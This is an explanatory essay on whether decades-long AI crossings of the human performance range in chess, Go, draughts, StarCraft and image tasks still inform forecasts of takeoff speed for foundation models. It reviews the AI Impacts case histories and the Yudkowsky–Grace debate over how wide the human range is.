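# Whether foundation models changed the reference class for AI crossing the human range

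## What the question is and why it matters for forecasts of AI

Computer programs took decades to get from beginner to champion at chess, Go and draughts. Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence have used those histories to predict how fast general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, will pass from ordinary human ability to the best human ability and beyond. Since about 2018 the leading AI systems have been of a different kind. A single model now works in many fields and often reaches human levels in several at about the same time. Forecasters therefore disagree about how much, if at all, the old histories still count as evidence.

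Older chess programs could only play chess. GPT-6.2 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, has been tested on many kinds of work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives release-day results for legal assignments, biological data analysis, scientific computing and office work. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis published its own scores the same day, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) adds physics, factual recall, interactive 3D scenes and robot planning. One of the release-day tests, Agents' Last Exam, covers 55 subfields by itself. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built it with more than 250 industry experts, largely from projects that professionals had already completed.

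Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise reports that one underlying model, before its release, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics, and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

A model that can do many kinds of tasks may still improve unevenly across them. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than its predecessor on the firm's overall index but no higher on its index of coding agents.

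### Measuring a passage through human ability

The *human range* on a task is the span of performance from a beginner, or an ordinary untrained person, to the best human. Chess is the clearest example because players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasts, put the range at about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for the best human on record, Magnus Carlsen in 2014.

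The bottom of the human range is partly a convention. If everybody counts, human performance on most tasks goes down to zero. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives the example of people in comas, who fail at almost any mental task. Forecasters want to know about normal people, so they start the range at a beginner's level.

A *crossing* happens when an AI system passes a stated human level on a stated measure. AI Impacts used ratings to date the crossing of the top human level in chess to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above any human rating before or since. Many people would date it to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match, though winning one match does not show that a player is stronger overall. The two measures give dates nine years apart, so a crossing needs to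 be defined by a specific measure.

*Traversal time* is the number of years AI takes to go from the bottom of the human range to the top on one measure. For chess the group counted about 49 years, from a 1957 program to Rybka. The group could not trace the source of the 1957 rating, so the starting point is uncertain, but an error of a few years would hardly matter here.

Traversal time can be measured for a whole field of research or for a single training run. The field took 49 years to cross the human range in chess. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, went from nothing to superhuman play in hours by playing against itself, once the field had worked out the method. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion question on the Effective Altruism Forum, measures from the first artificial system at some minimal level to the first superhuman one. AlphaZero's hours do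 not count by this definition, because programs at a weak human level had existed for decades. The post acknowledges that those hours may be more relevant for predicting how a transformative system would cross the human range. Nearly all the histories in this debate measure the field's time, and "traversal time" here always refers to the field's time.

A *human baseline* is the score of a specified group of people on a test, used as the level an AI must pass. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* compares AI models with several such baselines. It estimates that on technical and scientific benchmarks, AI models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the field in 2025, but it warns that data on human performance are sparse. The problem is worse for older systems. The project behind *AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried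 to measure how long AI took to go from the worst human performance to the best, but for some tasks researchers had only tested the machines against experts. Without a beginner's score, there is no way to date AI's entry into the human range or calculate how long it took to cross it.

### Takeoff and warning

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it. AI first crosses the upper part of the human range, which is the only part of takeoff for which the old record contains anything to measure.

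Katja Grace, who wrote most of AI Impacts' case histories, gave the plainest statement of the inference from games to general AI in a short essay, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015). She asked how long AI would take to get from normal human ability to Einstein's level. Chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players. Go looked similar, and backgammon took about two decades. Grace reasoned that if AI for single tasks generally moves slowly through the human range, then general AI should take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to at least that of an AI researcher. Others expect a quick passage because they think the human range is narrow.

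How quickly AI crosses the human range affects how much time governments and researchers have to prepare. Suppose a government needs five years to notice a change in what AI can do, pass a law and hire people to enforce it. If general AI improves at the pace of chess programs, the government can start when AI matches a poor clerk and finish more than forty years before AI outdoes the best experts. At the fast end of the record, AI Impacts (2020) lists image classification, in which AI took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. At that pace, the same government would finish two years late. Researchers who want to learn how such systems fail also benefit from a slow crossing, which gives them years of practice on systems that people can still easily check.

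Grace's end point, the competence of an AI researcher, also matters because AI that can do AI research may speed up later progress. AI could then take a long time to cross the lower part of the range and very little time to cross the upper part. This possibility is no longer remote. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's own risk framework.

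AI may also have already passed the bottom of the human range. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the model it released in September 2026 likely marks the onset of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The label is debatable, but if it is even roughly right, people need forecasts about the rest of the range and what lies above it, and they have less warning left than the time to cross the whole range would suggest.

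### How a foundation model differs from a chess program

A large group at Stanford University introduced the term *foundation model* in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They defined it as a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The foundation models that matter most here are large language models, which developers build in stages.

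Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, having it predict either a hidden word or the next word from the words so far. This requires no human labeling. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The text includes court judgments, chemistry, computer code and chess commentary, and one set of parameters has to work for all of it.

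Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they continue adjusting it on a smaller set of examples of the work they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Both methods matter a great deal to current systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

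Foundation models differ most clearly from chess programs in how people use them. A user writes a prompt, which describes the task in ordinary words, and the model attempts the task with no change to its parameters. Prompting began to work well with GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor. According to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically for this ability or anticipated it.

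When a programmer in 1985 found a better way to search chess positions, chess programs got better and translation programs did not. When a developer improves a foundation model, everything that people build on it can improve at once, and Bommasani and colleagues add that every product also inherits its defects. Before foundation models, AI generally improved at each task on a separate schedule. Grace relied on this in 2015 to argue that combining many narrow skills would probably not make general performance change much faster, with the skills "each progressing gradually through the human spectrum at different times." If one training run improves fifty skills together, they may cross the human range at the same time, and the assumption that they cross it at different times needs a new defense.

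### Why the line falls at about 2018

Bommasani and colleagues date the era of foundation models from the end of 2018, around the introduction of BERT, a Google language model that learned by filling in missing words. They say the change was partly sociological. Self-supervised language modeling (training on unlabeled text) was one specialty among several in language research before 2019, but afterward researchers normally started from BERT or a similar model for almost any task involving text. Faster chips, far more data and the Transformer, a network design suited to parallel hardware, had made the models powerful enough to be used this way.

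The line is blurry because the underlying ideas were older. For years before BERT, computer vision researchers had been training networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, then reusing what the networks had learned for other visual tasks. Language researchers had word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words and that many programs could share. In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained a network on an exercise much like BERT's. The ImageNet work lacked scale, because people had to label every photograph and labeling is expensive. Collobert and Weston did not separate the stages of training. They trained on the general exercise and the final tasks together, so they did not end up with one finished model that others could adapt later.

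The three-year crossing in image classification took place on ImageNet, with networks that researchers then reused elsewhere. It could be grouped with chess, as a system doing one task, or with the language models, as an early case of general features learned from a lot of data. It is one of the fastest crossings in the old record, so whichever group includes it looks faster, which affects forecasts based on that group.

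### Choosing the cases to learn from

A *reference class* is the set of past cases whose outcomes someone uses to predict a new case. Every case belongs to many classes. Suppose a bank wants to estimate the chance that a new restaurant in a railway station will close within a year, and the owner has already run two successful restaurants. The bank could look at new restaurants, businesses in stations, or third ventures by successful owners. The restaurant belongs to all three classes, and the bank would get a different figure from each. It could look only at cases that share every feature, but the more closely the cases match, the fewer there are.

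General AI is in the same position. It belongs with chess and Go as an AI system climbing a scale of human skill, and that class predicts that crossing the human range will take decades. But it may also belong with image classification, because both use large neural networks that learn from a lot of data, and then the prediction is a few years. The best-fitting class is general models that have crossed the whole human range in most kinds of work, but there is no agreed example of one.

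Philosophers of probability can remove the contradiction by treating every probability as relative to a description. The chance of a traversal in under five years given that something is an AI system is then a different quantity from the chance given that it is a foundation model, and both figures can be correct. But a forecaster still has to choose which figure to act on. Saying that probabilities are only degrees of belief doesn't solve this either, because the forecaster must still decide which cases should shape the belief.

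Better statistics will not settle it either, at least for takeoff. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert distinguish estimating one individual probability from making a great many such predictions at once. They argue that statistical tools can reduce the difficulty when there are many predictions but cannot solve it for the single case. Such tools might help predict next year's scores on several hundred benchmarks, but the passage of general AI through the human range is a single case, since it will happen only once.

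The choice of reference class therefore has to depend on whether the causes that made AI slow to cross the human range in chess also applied to language models. AI Impacts noted in its account of the old record that past crossing rates are less informative if future progress comes about in a substantially different way. It gave the example of AI that improves itself, and foundation models may be another.

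### Three separate disputes

People who argue over the record from before foundation models are often arguing about different questions. One is whether a forecaster should still expect general AI to take decades to cross the human range, given that AI took decades to do so in chess and Go.

Another is over the shape of progress, whether AI climbs through the human range in small steps or jumps across a large part of it. A forecaster can be right about how long the crossing takes and wrong about its shape. AI Impacts reports that draughts programs took around forty years to get from respectable amateur to world class, but it had no information on whether they improved steadily in between. A three-year crossing could be smooth, with a small gain every month. The two patterns call for different preparations, because steady progress over three years lets people extrapolate even if it leaves them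 little time to act, while forty years that end in a jump could surprise them as much as if they had no history to extrapolate from.

The remaining dispute is over what to use instead if the old record fails on either count. Dropping the game histories leaves a forecaster with about eight years of foundation models, and many of the entries in that record come from the same few models. The forecaster could instead keep the game histories at a reduced weight, but would then have to specify the weight.

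## How long single-task systems took to cross the human range

Most arguments from the old record rely on six short case histories that AI Impacts published between 2018 and 2020. Each describes how *single-task systems*, AI systems built and trained for one task, improved from a low human level to a high one. The dates in the table come from these case histories.

| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years |
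|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Program at beginner's strength, 1957 | Rating above any human's, 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | Program probably at beginner's strength, about 1956 | Six draws with the world champion, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | Program better than beginners, before 1987 | Win over the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Program able to beat a recent learner, 1998 | Win over a strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
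| Diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) | Just below eye doctors, 1996 | Level with eye doctors, 2016 | about 20 |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained person's level, 2012 | Trained person's level, 2015 | 3 |

Nearly every date here needs a caveat, and some need several.

### Chess

Chess has the best data of the six because of its Elo ratings. A player rated x points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400)) of the points, with a draw worth half a point. A 200-point lead gives an expected share of just under 76 percent, as Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. The human range, from 800 to 2882, spans a little over ten 200-point steps. By the formula, a beginner would have to play Magnus Carlsen about 160,000 times to expect a single point.

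The evidence for when machines entered the human range is much weaker. AI Impacts took its first data point from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The caption in his *ROBOT* (1998) gives computer chess a rating of 800 in 1956, but AI Impacts read the point as 1957. It probably represents a program that Alex Bernstein wrote at IBM. Moravec gave no source. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, years before any computer could play a complete game. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's later date and concluded that machines had entered the human range by 1957.

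Descriptions of Bernstein's program broadly support this. The Computer History Museum's *First Tests* says that novices could beat it, while History of Information reports that it could beat an inexperienced player. *The History of Computer Chess* (Ginger_GM, 2019) quotes Bernstein as remembering "a sort of respectable beginner's game". These accounts fit a rating near 800, but nobody measured one.

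The first machine to earn a chess rating against people was Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT and entered in human tournaments in 1967. Sources disagree on its rating. The museum's *Getting Going* gives 1400, while *MacHack Attack* gives 1493 at the end of 1967 and 1529 a year later. Greenblatt later recalled 1523. All of these ratings put the program at about the level of an average American tournament player, roughly a third of the way up the human range.

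Chess programs could be said to have reached the top of the human range in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, or in 2006, based on Rybka's rating on the Swedish list. Because there were few games to go on, Regan rated the moves in the 1997 match by comparing each with the choices of a strong chess program. He estimated that Deep Blue played at 2850, give or take 190, and Kasparov at only 2585, give or take 260. Kasparov's best official rating was 2851, so it is unclear whether Deep Blue was better than Kasparov at his peak.

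The 2006 date has a different problem because the Swedish list rates programs by their games against each other, and Regan points out that such games do not tie the ratings to the human scale. The list also uses standard computers, whereas Deep Blue was a supercomputer with custom chips. So part of the nine-year gap is the time it took for standard computers to reach championship level. The program Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and beat him 4–2 in 2006, which suggests that the change was gradual.

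AI Impacts' estimate of 49 years for chess runs from Bernstein's program to Rybka. Ending at Deep Blue instead gives 40 years. Starting with Mac Hack, the first program with a real rating, gives 39 years to Rybka and 30 to Deep Blue, but this later start leaves out the bottom third of the range. Programs first earned master-level ratings, above 2200, in the early 1980s, so even going from master to champion took at least about 14 years.

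Progress was steady as well as slow. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump in the Swedish ratings between 1984 and 2018, worth about four years of ordinary progress. It came in 2008, when the list moved to faster computers and a strong new version of Rybka arrived. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) takes its figures for 1985 to 2019 from the same Swedish list, by way of Chess.com, so they aren't independent confirmation. They were also copied by hand from a video.

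### Go, draughts and StarCraft

Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu, then up through the amateur dan grades to 9 dan professional. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs passed beginners some time before 1987. Early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ranks, which is why the estimate relies on informed guesses by a Go wiki and by David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program. Fotland warned that the early data were poor. The first Go program dates from 1968, so crossing the human range could have taken 30 to 49 years.

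The end date is firmer. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Three games are weak evidence of who is stronger, but by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won even 11 percent of its games against Ke, the October version should beat him more than half the time.

Progress in Go was also much less smooth than in chess. From the late 1980s until 2000, an annual contest set the best program against strong teenage trainees, who gave it extra stones at the start. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the handicap the program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not fall at all over another three years. Progress was faster still at the end. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) counts twenty years between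 programs losing to children despite a huge head start and the defeat of the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, but only six months between the first win over any professional and that match. Both counts are right, but the six months cover only the gap between a professional and a champion, which is a small part of the human range, though it may be the part people care about most.

For English draughts (checkers), AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses results against human players, mostly taken from Wikipedia, in which AI Impacts found several discrepancies. It dates the start of the crossing to 1956, when Arthur Samuel's program appeared on television. AI Impacts could not establish how well the program played, and inferred that it was at beginner level partly from a story that IBM's share price rose when shareholders saw it. A later historian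 of the game also wrote that Samuel soon had a program that easily beat novices. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM promoted as a former state champion, although he did not win that title until four years after the game. AI Impacts says the crossing took at least 33 years if the 1956 date is wrong, but counting from its own date for the Nealey game gives 32.

The best human draughts player, Marion Tinsley, was far better than the second-best. The program Chinook drew six games with him in 1994, then became champion when he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. It never won a match against him. Chinook may well have passed the second-best player earlier, so ending the human range at Tinsley rather than at another top player adds years to the crossing time.

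StarCraft is a strategy video game in which players command armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, starts the crossing in 1998, when the game came out, because people who write programs to play StarCraft said in private that a program could have beaten a new player from the beginning. The crossing ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa 5–0. Korzekwa calls this about 21 years, although the dates are 20 years apart. The start and end dates also refer to different games, because AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II.

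MaNa was about 13th in that year's championship standings, so the match did not test AlphaStar against the top of the human range. Scientific American reported in *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* that AlphaStar later placed in the top 0.15 percent of 90,000 players on the European servers, so more than a hundred players could still have ranked above it. Many observers also thought AlphaStar had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human can, and Korzekwa (2019) judged this complaint mostly correct in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. If the task is defined more strictly, the crossing took longer than 20 years.

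### Photographs and eye scans

ImageNet is the outlier. The task is to look at a photograph and name up to five categories, one of which must be right. There is no population of ImageNet players, so AI Impacts made its own human baseline. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) reports that five staff and friends took the test with no time limit and scored between 74 and 89 percent, with a median of 81. AI Impacts set the top of the range at the 5.1 percent error rate of the better of two annotators who had practiced on a few hundred images.

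The best program in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2 percent. A neural network now known as AlexNet passed the median tester in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3 percent, and another network passed the annotator in 2015, with 4.5 percent. Five testers is a very small sample, but the result doesn't depend much on which of them sets the bottom of the human range. The crossing starts in about 2011 if the weakest tester does, and in 2013 at the earliest if the strongest does, so it takes four years or less in either case.

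The choice of where to set the top of the human range matters more. Nobody trains for years to classify ImageNet photographs, so the best human score on record, a 5.1 percent error rate, belongs to someone who had practiced briefly. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats that rate as average human performance and sets the superhuman threshold at half of it, which puts superhuman performance in 2017.

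Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye, which doctors diagnose from photographs. Graders are measured by sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes they correctly pass. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson (2018) finds that 14 ophthalmologists averaged 82 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, judged against the pooled opinion of several experts. The first algorithm, in 1996, had 88.4 percent sensitivity and 83.5 percent specificity. It caught more disease than the average ophthalmologist but raised about three times as many false alarms. Google's algorithm of late 2016 reached 97.5 percent sensitivity and 93.4 percent specificity, on par with the eight ophthalmologists who took the same test.

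Johnson's summary gives about ten years for this, but 1996 to 2016 is twenty. The case starts just below expert level and ends at or slightly above it, so those twenty years cover only a short stretch near the top of the human range and leave out beginner level.

Whether AI had finished crossing the human range by 2016 depends on which doctors count as the best. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* describes a study in which the algorithm was clearly more accurate than general ophthalmologists but too close to retina specialists to tell which was better. Laboratory scores were also hard to repeat in clinics. The first system cleared by American regulators had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent in a trial with 900 patients, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. In Thailand,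 another system matched retina specialists but rejected 8 to 39 percent of the images as too poor to read.

### Why the programs improved

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so the number of positions grows exponentially with each step, and programmers looked for ways to skip most of them. The most important, alpha-beta search, abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it is worse than a move already found. Regan estimates that this cuts the effective number of choices at each step to about six. Later shortcuts, which search unpromising moves less deeply, bring it below two.

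Chess took so long partly because computing power had to grow exponentially for ratings to rise roughly linearly. With alpha-beta search alone, each extra step of lookahead needs about six times the computation, and experiments in the 1970s found that an extra step was worth about 200 Elo points, with smaller gains at greater depths. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points in programs from 1957 to 2019. At that rate, crossing the human range takes between eight and nine tenfold increases. The computing power in use grew by 38 percent a year, or about tenfold every seven years, which implies a crossing time of around 60 years, somewhat longer than it actually took.

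Thompson and colleagues report that computing power accounts for 88 percent of the variation in chess strength. That figure overstates hardware's share, because software improved over the same decades and a comparison across years attributes some of its gains to hardware. Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer. Regan describes a contest in which a new program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old one running on hardware fifty times faster. People were already arguing about this in 1997, when Simon and Munakata objected in *AI Lessons* to IBM's account of Deep Blue as a triumph of parallel processing.

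Chess also got a disproportionate share of hardware. *AI's Sudden Boil* notes that because the game was prestigious, large companies lent their most powerful machines and researchers designed special chips. A less prestigious task might have taken longer to cross the human range with the same ideas.

Progress in Go required better ideas as well as faster machines. Thompson and colleagues found almost the same gain per tenfold increase in computing power, 246 points, but computing power accounted for only 49 percent of the variation. A chess program can judge fairly well who is winning by counting pieces, but no similarly simple count works in Go. In 2006 programmers got around this with Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays a position out to the end many times and favors the moves that win most often. AlphaGo then added neural networks trained to judge positions using human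 games and self-play. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that it also used at least 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue.

AI crossed the human range on ImageNet almost entirely through learning. Earlier programs relied on features designed by hand, such as edges and textures. AlexNet learned its own features from the ImageNet photographs, which first became available in 2009. It was trained on graphics chips that had only recently become fast enough. Google's eye-disease algorithm and AlphaStar also depended on large neural networks.

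### How much six cases can support

Four of the six cases are games, where people keep the ratings and match results needed to date a crossing. For limit poker, for example, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports 18 years between a better-than-average program and a practically unbeatable one. Most kinds of paid work have no comparable record.

The set also includes only tasks on which AI had crossed the human range, or nearly had, by about 2020. It excludes tasks on which AI was still partway through the range, such as handling objects with human dexterity, and those are likely to be the slow ones. Leaving them out probably makes the six cases understate how long the older methods needed.

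The chess range is also much wider, running from a novice to the best player in history, while the ImageNet range runs from a casual tester to somebody who had practiced on a few hundred pictures. It might be fairer to compare ImageNet's three years with the roughly ten years chess programs took to get from a beginner's level to an average tournament player's, from Bernstein's program to Mac Hack. That is far less than the 49 years chess programs took to cross the full range, but still about three times as long as ImageNet took, so the narrow range explains only part of why ImageNet was quick.

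With so few cases, the spread is at least as informative as the average. The slowest crossing took about 16 times as long as the fastest. The average, about 27 years, would have been wrong by more than two decades as a prediction for either chess or ImageNet. The width of the spread is also easy to miss, because AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* (2022), the wiki page that lists the case histories, leaves out ImageNet. A reader who starts there finds nothing faster than the "around ten years" in Johnson's summary.

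The six cases are also not independent. Chess and draughts programs both relied on searching ahead, got an early start at IBM, and gained from the same decades of cheaper computing. Some people also worked on more than one game. Jonathan Schaeffer wrote a chess program that tied for first in the 1986 world computer championship, then worked on the draughts program that took the title in 1994, and later on poker. In his account of part of this history on ChessBase, Schaeffer quotes David Levy, a guest commentator at the yearly computer chess tournaments, who saw programmers get ideas from each other during the games and between rounds. Levy thought this was the main reason chess programs got stronger every year.

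The remaining four crossings all ended between 2015 and 2018, three of them with systems from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind. Large neural networks running on fast chips completed each one. The crossing times differ mostly because older methods had made different amounts of progress by then. Go programs had been inside the human range since before 1987, whereas image classifiers had not yet entered it when the networks arrived. If the networks had become practical five years later, the Go, StarCraft and retinopathy crossings would probably have taken up to five years longer, while ImageNet might still have taken three, because both its start and its end would have come later. Of these four, only ImageNet shows how long large neural networks took to cross a whole measured range by themselves.

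## Arguments for and against carrying the old record over

Some researchers expected general AI to cross the human range very quickly, whatever had happened in chess. Their argument goes back to *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky drew two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On the scale he preferred, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right.

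Yudkowsky drew Einstein close to the village idiot on a scale of intelligence because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps differ by a few minor genetic changes. A chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky it seemed wrong, because Einstein should be far off to the right.

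They may have had different scales in mind. In a discussion of the essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon pointed out that minds can be ranked by how much design work it takes to build them, or by what they can accomplish. Humans are obviously close together on the design scale, since evolution took far longer to separate them from chimpanzees than from each other, but they are less obviously close in what they can accomplish. Yudkowsky granted the distinction but doubted that the two scales diverge much. He argued that a biased enough measure, such as the number of times someone has invented general relativity, can make any gap look enormous. He added that accomplishments also depend on circumstances. If one of two identical Einsteins spends his life in an asylum, the other will look far more intelligent.

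That is a good reason not to measure intelligence by fame. But forecasters mostly want to know what AI will be able to do, and the game records measure performance under fairly equal conditions.

The essay contains no estimate of how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, spelled out what many readers inferred. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein on January 2. This follows from Yudkowsky's drawing only if a small difference between two brains means a small amount of engineering work.

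### Broken rocket cars

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejected that assumption with an analogy to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow car in the yard may just have a broken fuel tank, which an afternoon of tinkering will fix because almost all the design work for a fast car is already done. A car built from scratch that reaches two miles an hour has none of that design work behind it and might need two centuries to catch up. Its builder would therefore be wrong to conclude, from how similar the cars in the yard are, that it will soon be fast too.

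People could differ in ability because some carry more harmful mutations than others. These mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so the population always carries some. Grace argues that this would produce a wide spread of ability whether or not the human design was easy to improve, so the spread is weak evidence of how hard it is to engineer a better brain. It would be stronger evidence if the harm from a typical mutation tracked the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain.

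There is some genetic support for this. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a published discussion, gives a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 between brain volume and measures of cognitive function, which would account for only 9 to 16 percent of the variation. It also says that disruptive mutations probably contribute a good deal of the genetic variation, though this is expected rather than measured.

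Grace also pointed out that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. AI passed the level of dead humans long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon pass living humans. A reader objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed and replied that clever and less clever brains must also differ in important ways that their overall structure doesn't show.

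Another objection was that computers might improve quickly by becoming better copies of a single design, as the slow rocket car would if someone repaired it. Grace answered that the best AI is by definition the best people have managed to build, and that it would be strange for a heavily funded field to have a good design but only broken copies of it. This answer was stronger in 2015 than it is now, because developers can get much better work out of a finished language model by improving its prompts and tools. A model may therefore perform below its potential for a while, like a broken copy of a good design.

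Grace's argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but gives no reason to expect a slow crossing. AI Impacts accepts this, and says we can infer little about AI's pace from the differences between people without knowing what causes them. Its case for a slow crossing rests on evidence about performance. It cites a 1957 study in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, and a mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. It also cites games, including chess, where AI took four decades to cross the human range. Grace used chess as direct evidence against the argument that the crossing should be fast because human brains are similar.

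Even the fast cases look slower on this approach. IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of weaker *Jeopardy!* champions to beating the best player in 2011. AI Impacts had no figures for beginners, but guessed from other games that the full human range is at least four times as wide, which would mean a decade or more. The guess relies on *Jeopardy!* resembling those games, so it isn't evidence that they are similar.

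### Why people might differ so much

Alexander found both sides persuasive and tried to reconcile them. He thought mutations explained why people differ, but he was not satisfied with that explanation alone. A mouse still seemed to him immeasurably further from an average person than the average person is from Einstein, which implied that AI should still spend most of its time below the human range.

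Alexander then considered whether chess is simply a bad fit for the brain. The brain might be like a powerful gaming computer locked so that it only runs *Minecraft*. Someone who needs a calculator can build one out of blocks inside the game, but it manages only a couple of operations a second however powerful the computer is. People may play chess in a similarly indirect way, with the best players able to use more of the brain. The wide human range in chess would then be specific to chess and similar tasks. His counterexample was driving, which uses vision and coordination that evolution had long refined. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

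Perhaps machines are far above humans at some parts of a task and far below at others, and average out somewhere in between. Alexander thought this was partly true but found it surprising that the average should land inside the human range so often. A reader gave the good answer that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance, so there are no matches at compiling spreadsheets, for example. The published record will therefore contain too many tasks on which machines spent a long time at roughly human level.

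Alexander's favorite explanation was that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are huge. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on a scale of animal intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that takes five years to reach the chimpanzee and continues at the same rate needs another 45 years to reach Einstein, and most of those years fall inside the human range. As a very rough check, he compared brain sizes, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters in a sample of 46 men and from about 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The largest and smallest human brains in the sample therefore differ by nearly as much as the smallest human brain and a large chimpanzee's. This doesn't establish much, because brain volume is only weakly related to ability.

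This explanation also suggests that AI could cross even a wide human range quickly. If evolution covered such a distance in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works. Alexander compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which is hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He noted that chess engines and self-driving cars had not improved this way. Language models have come closer, as the much larger GPT-3 showed.

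### What has to be alike

The chess figures show how width and speed combine. Let W be the width of the human range in rating points, g the points gained from each tenfold increase in computing power, and r the number of tenfold increases per year. The traversal time is then roughly

T = W / (g × r).

With the chess figures (W = 2,082, g = 242, r = 0.14), this gives the earlier estimate of around 60 years. If computing power grew fourfold a year instead of by 38 percent, with the width of the range and everything else unchanged, r would be about 0.6 and the crossing would take 14 years.

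A forecaster who carries the old record over to general AI has to assume that W, g and r are similar, or that their differences cancel out.

The width of the human range is hard to compare between chess and general intelligence. Years of study separate a chess beginner from a champion. AI Impacts suggests that training may have less effect on general intelligence, which would make the range narrower. But Einstein had also studied physics for years, so training may matter as much in most skilled work as it does in chess.

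The value of g depends on the source of improvement. Chess programs improved by searching further ahead, while language models improved mostly by learning from more data with larger networks. Inputs per year also differ, because chess researchers mostly relied on computers getting cheaper, whereas AI companies now also spend far more each year.

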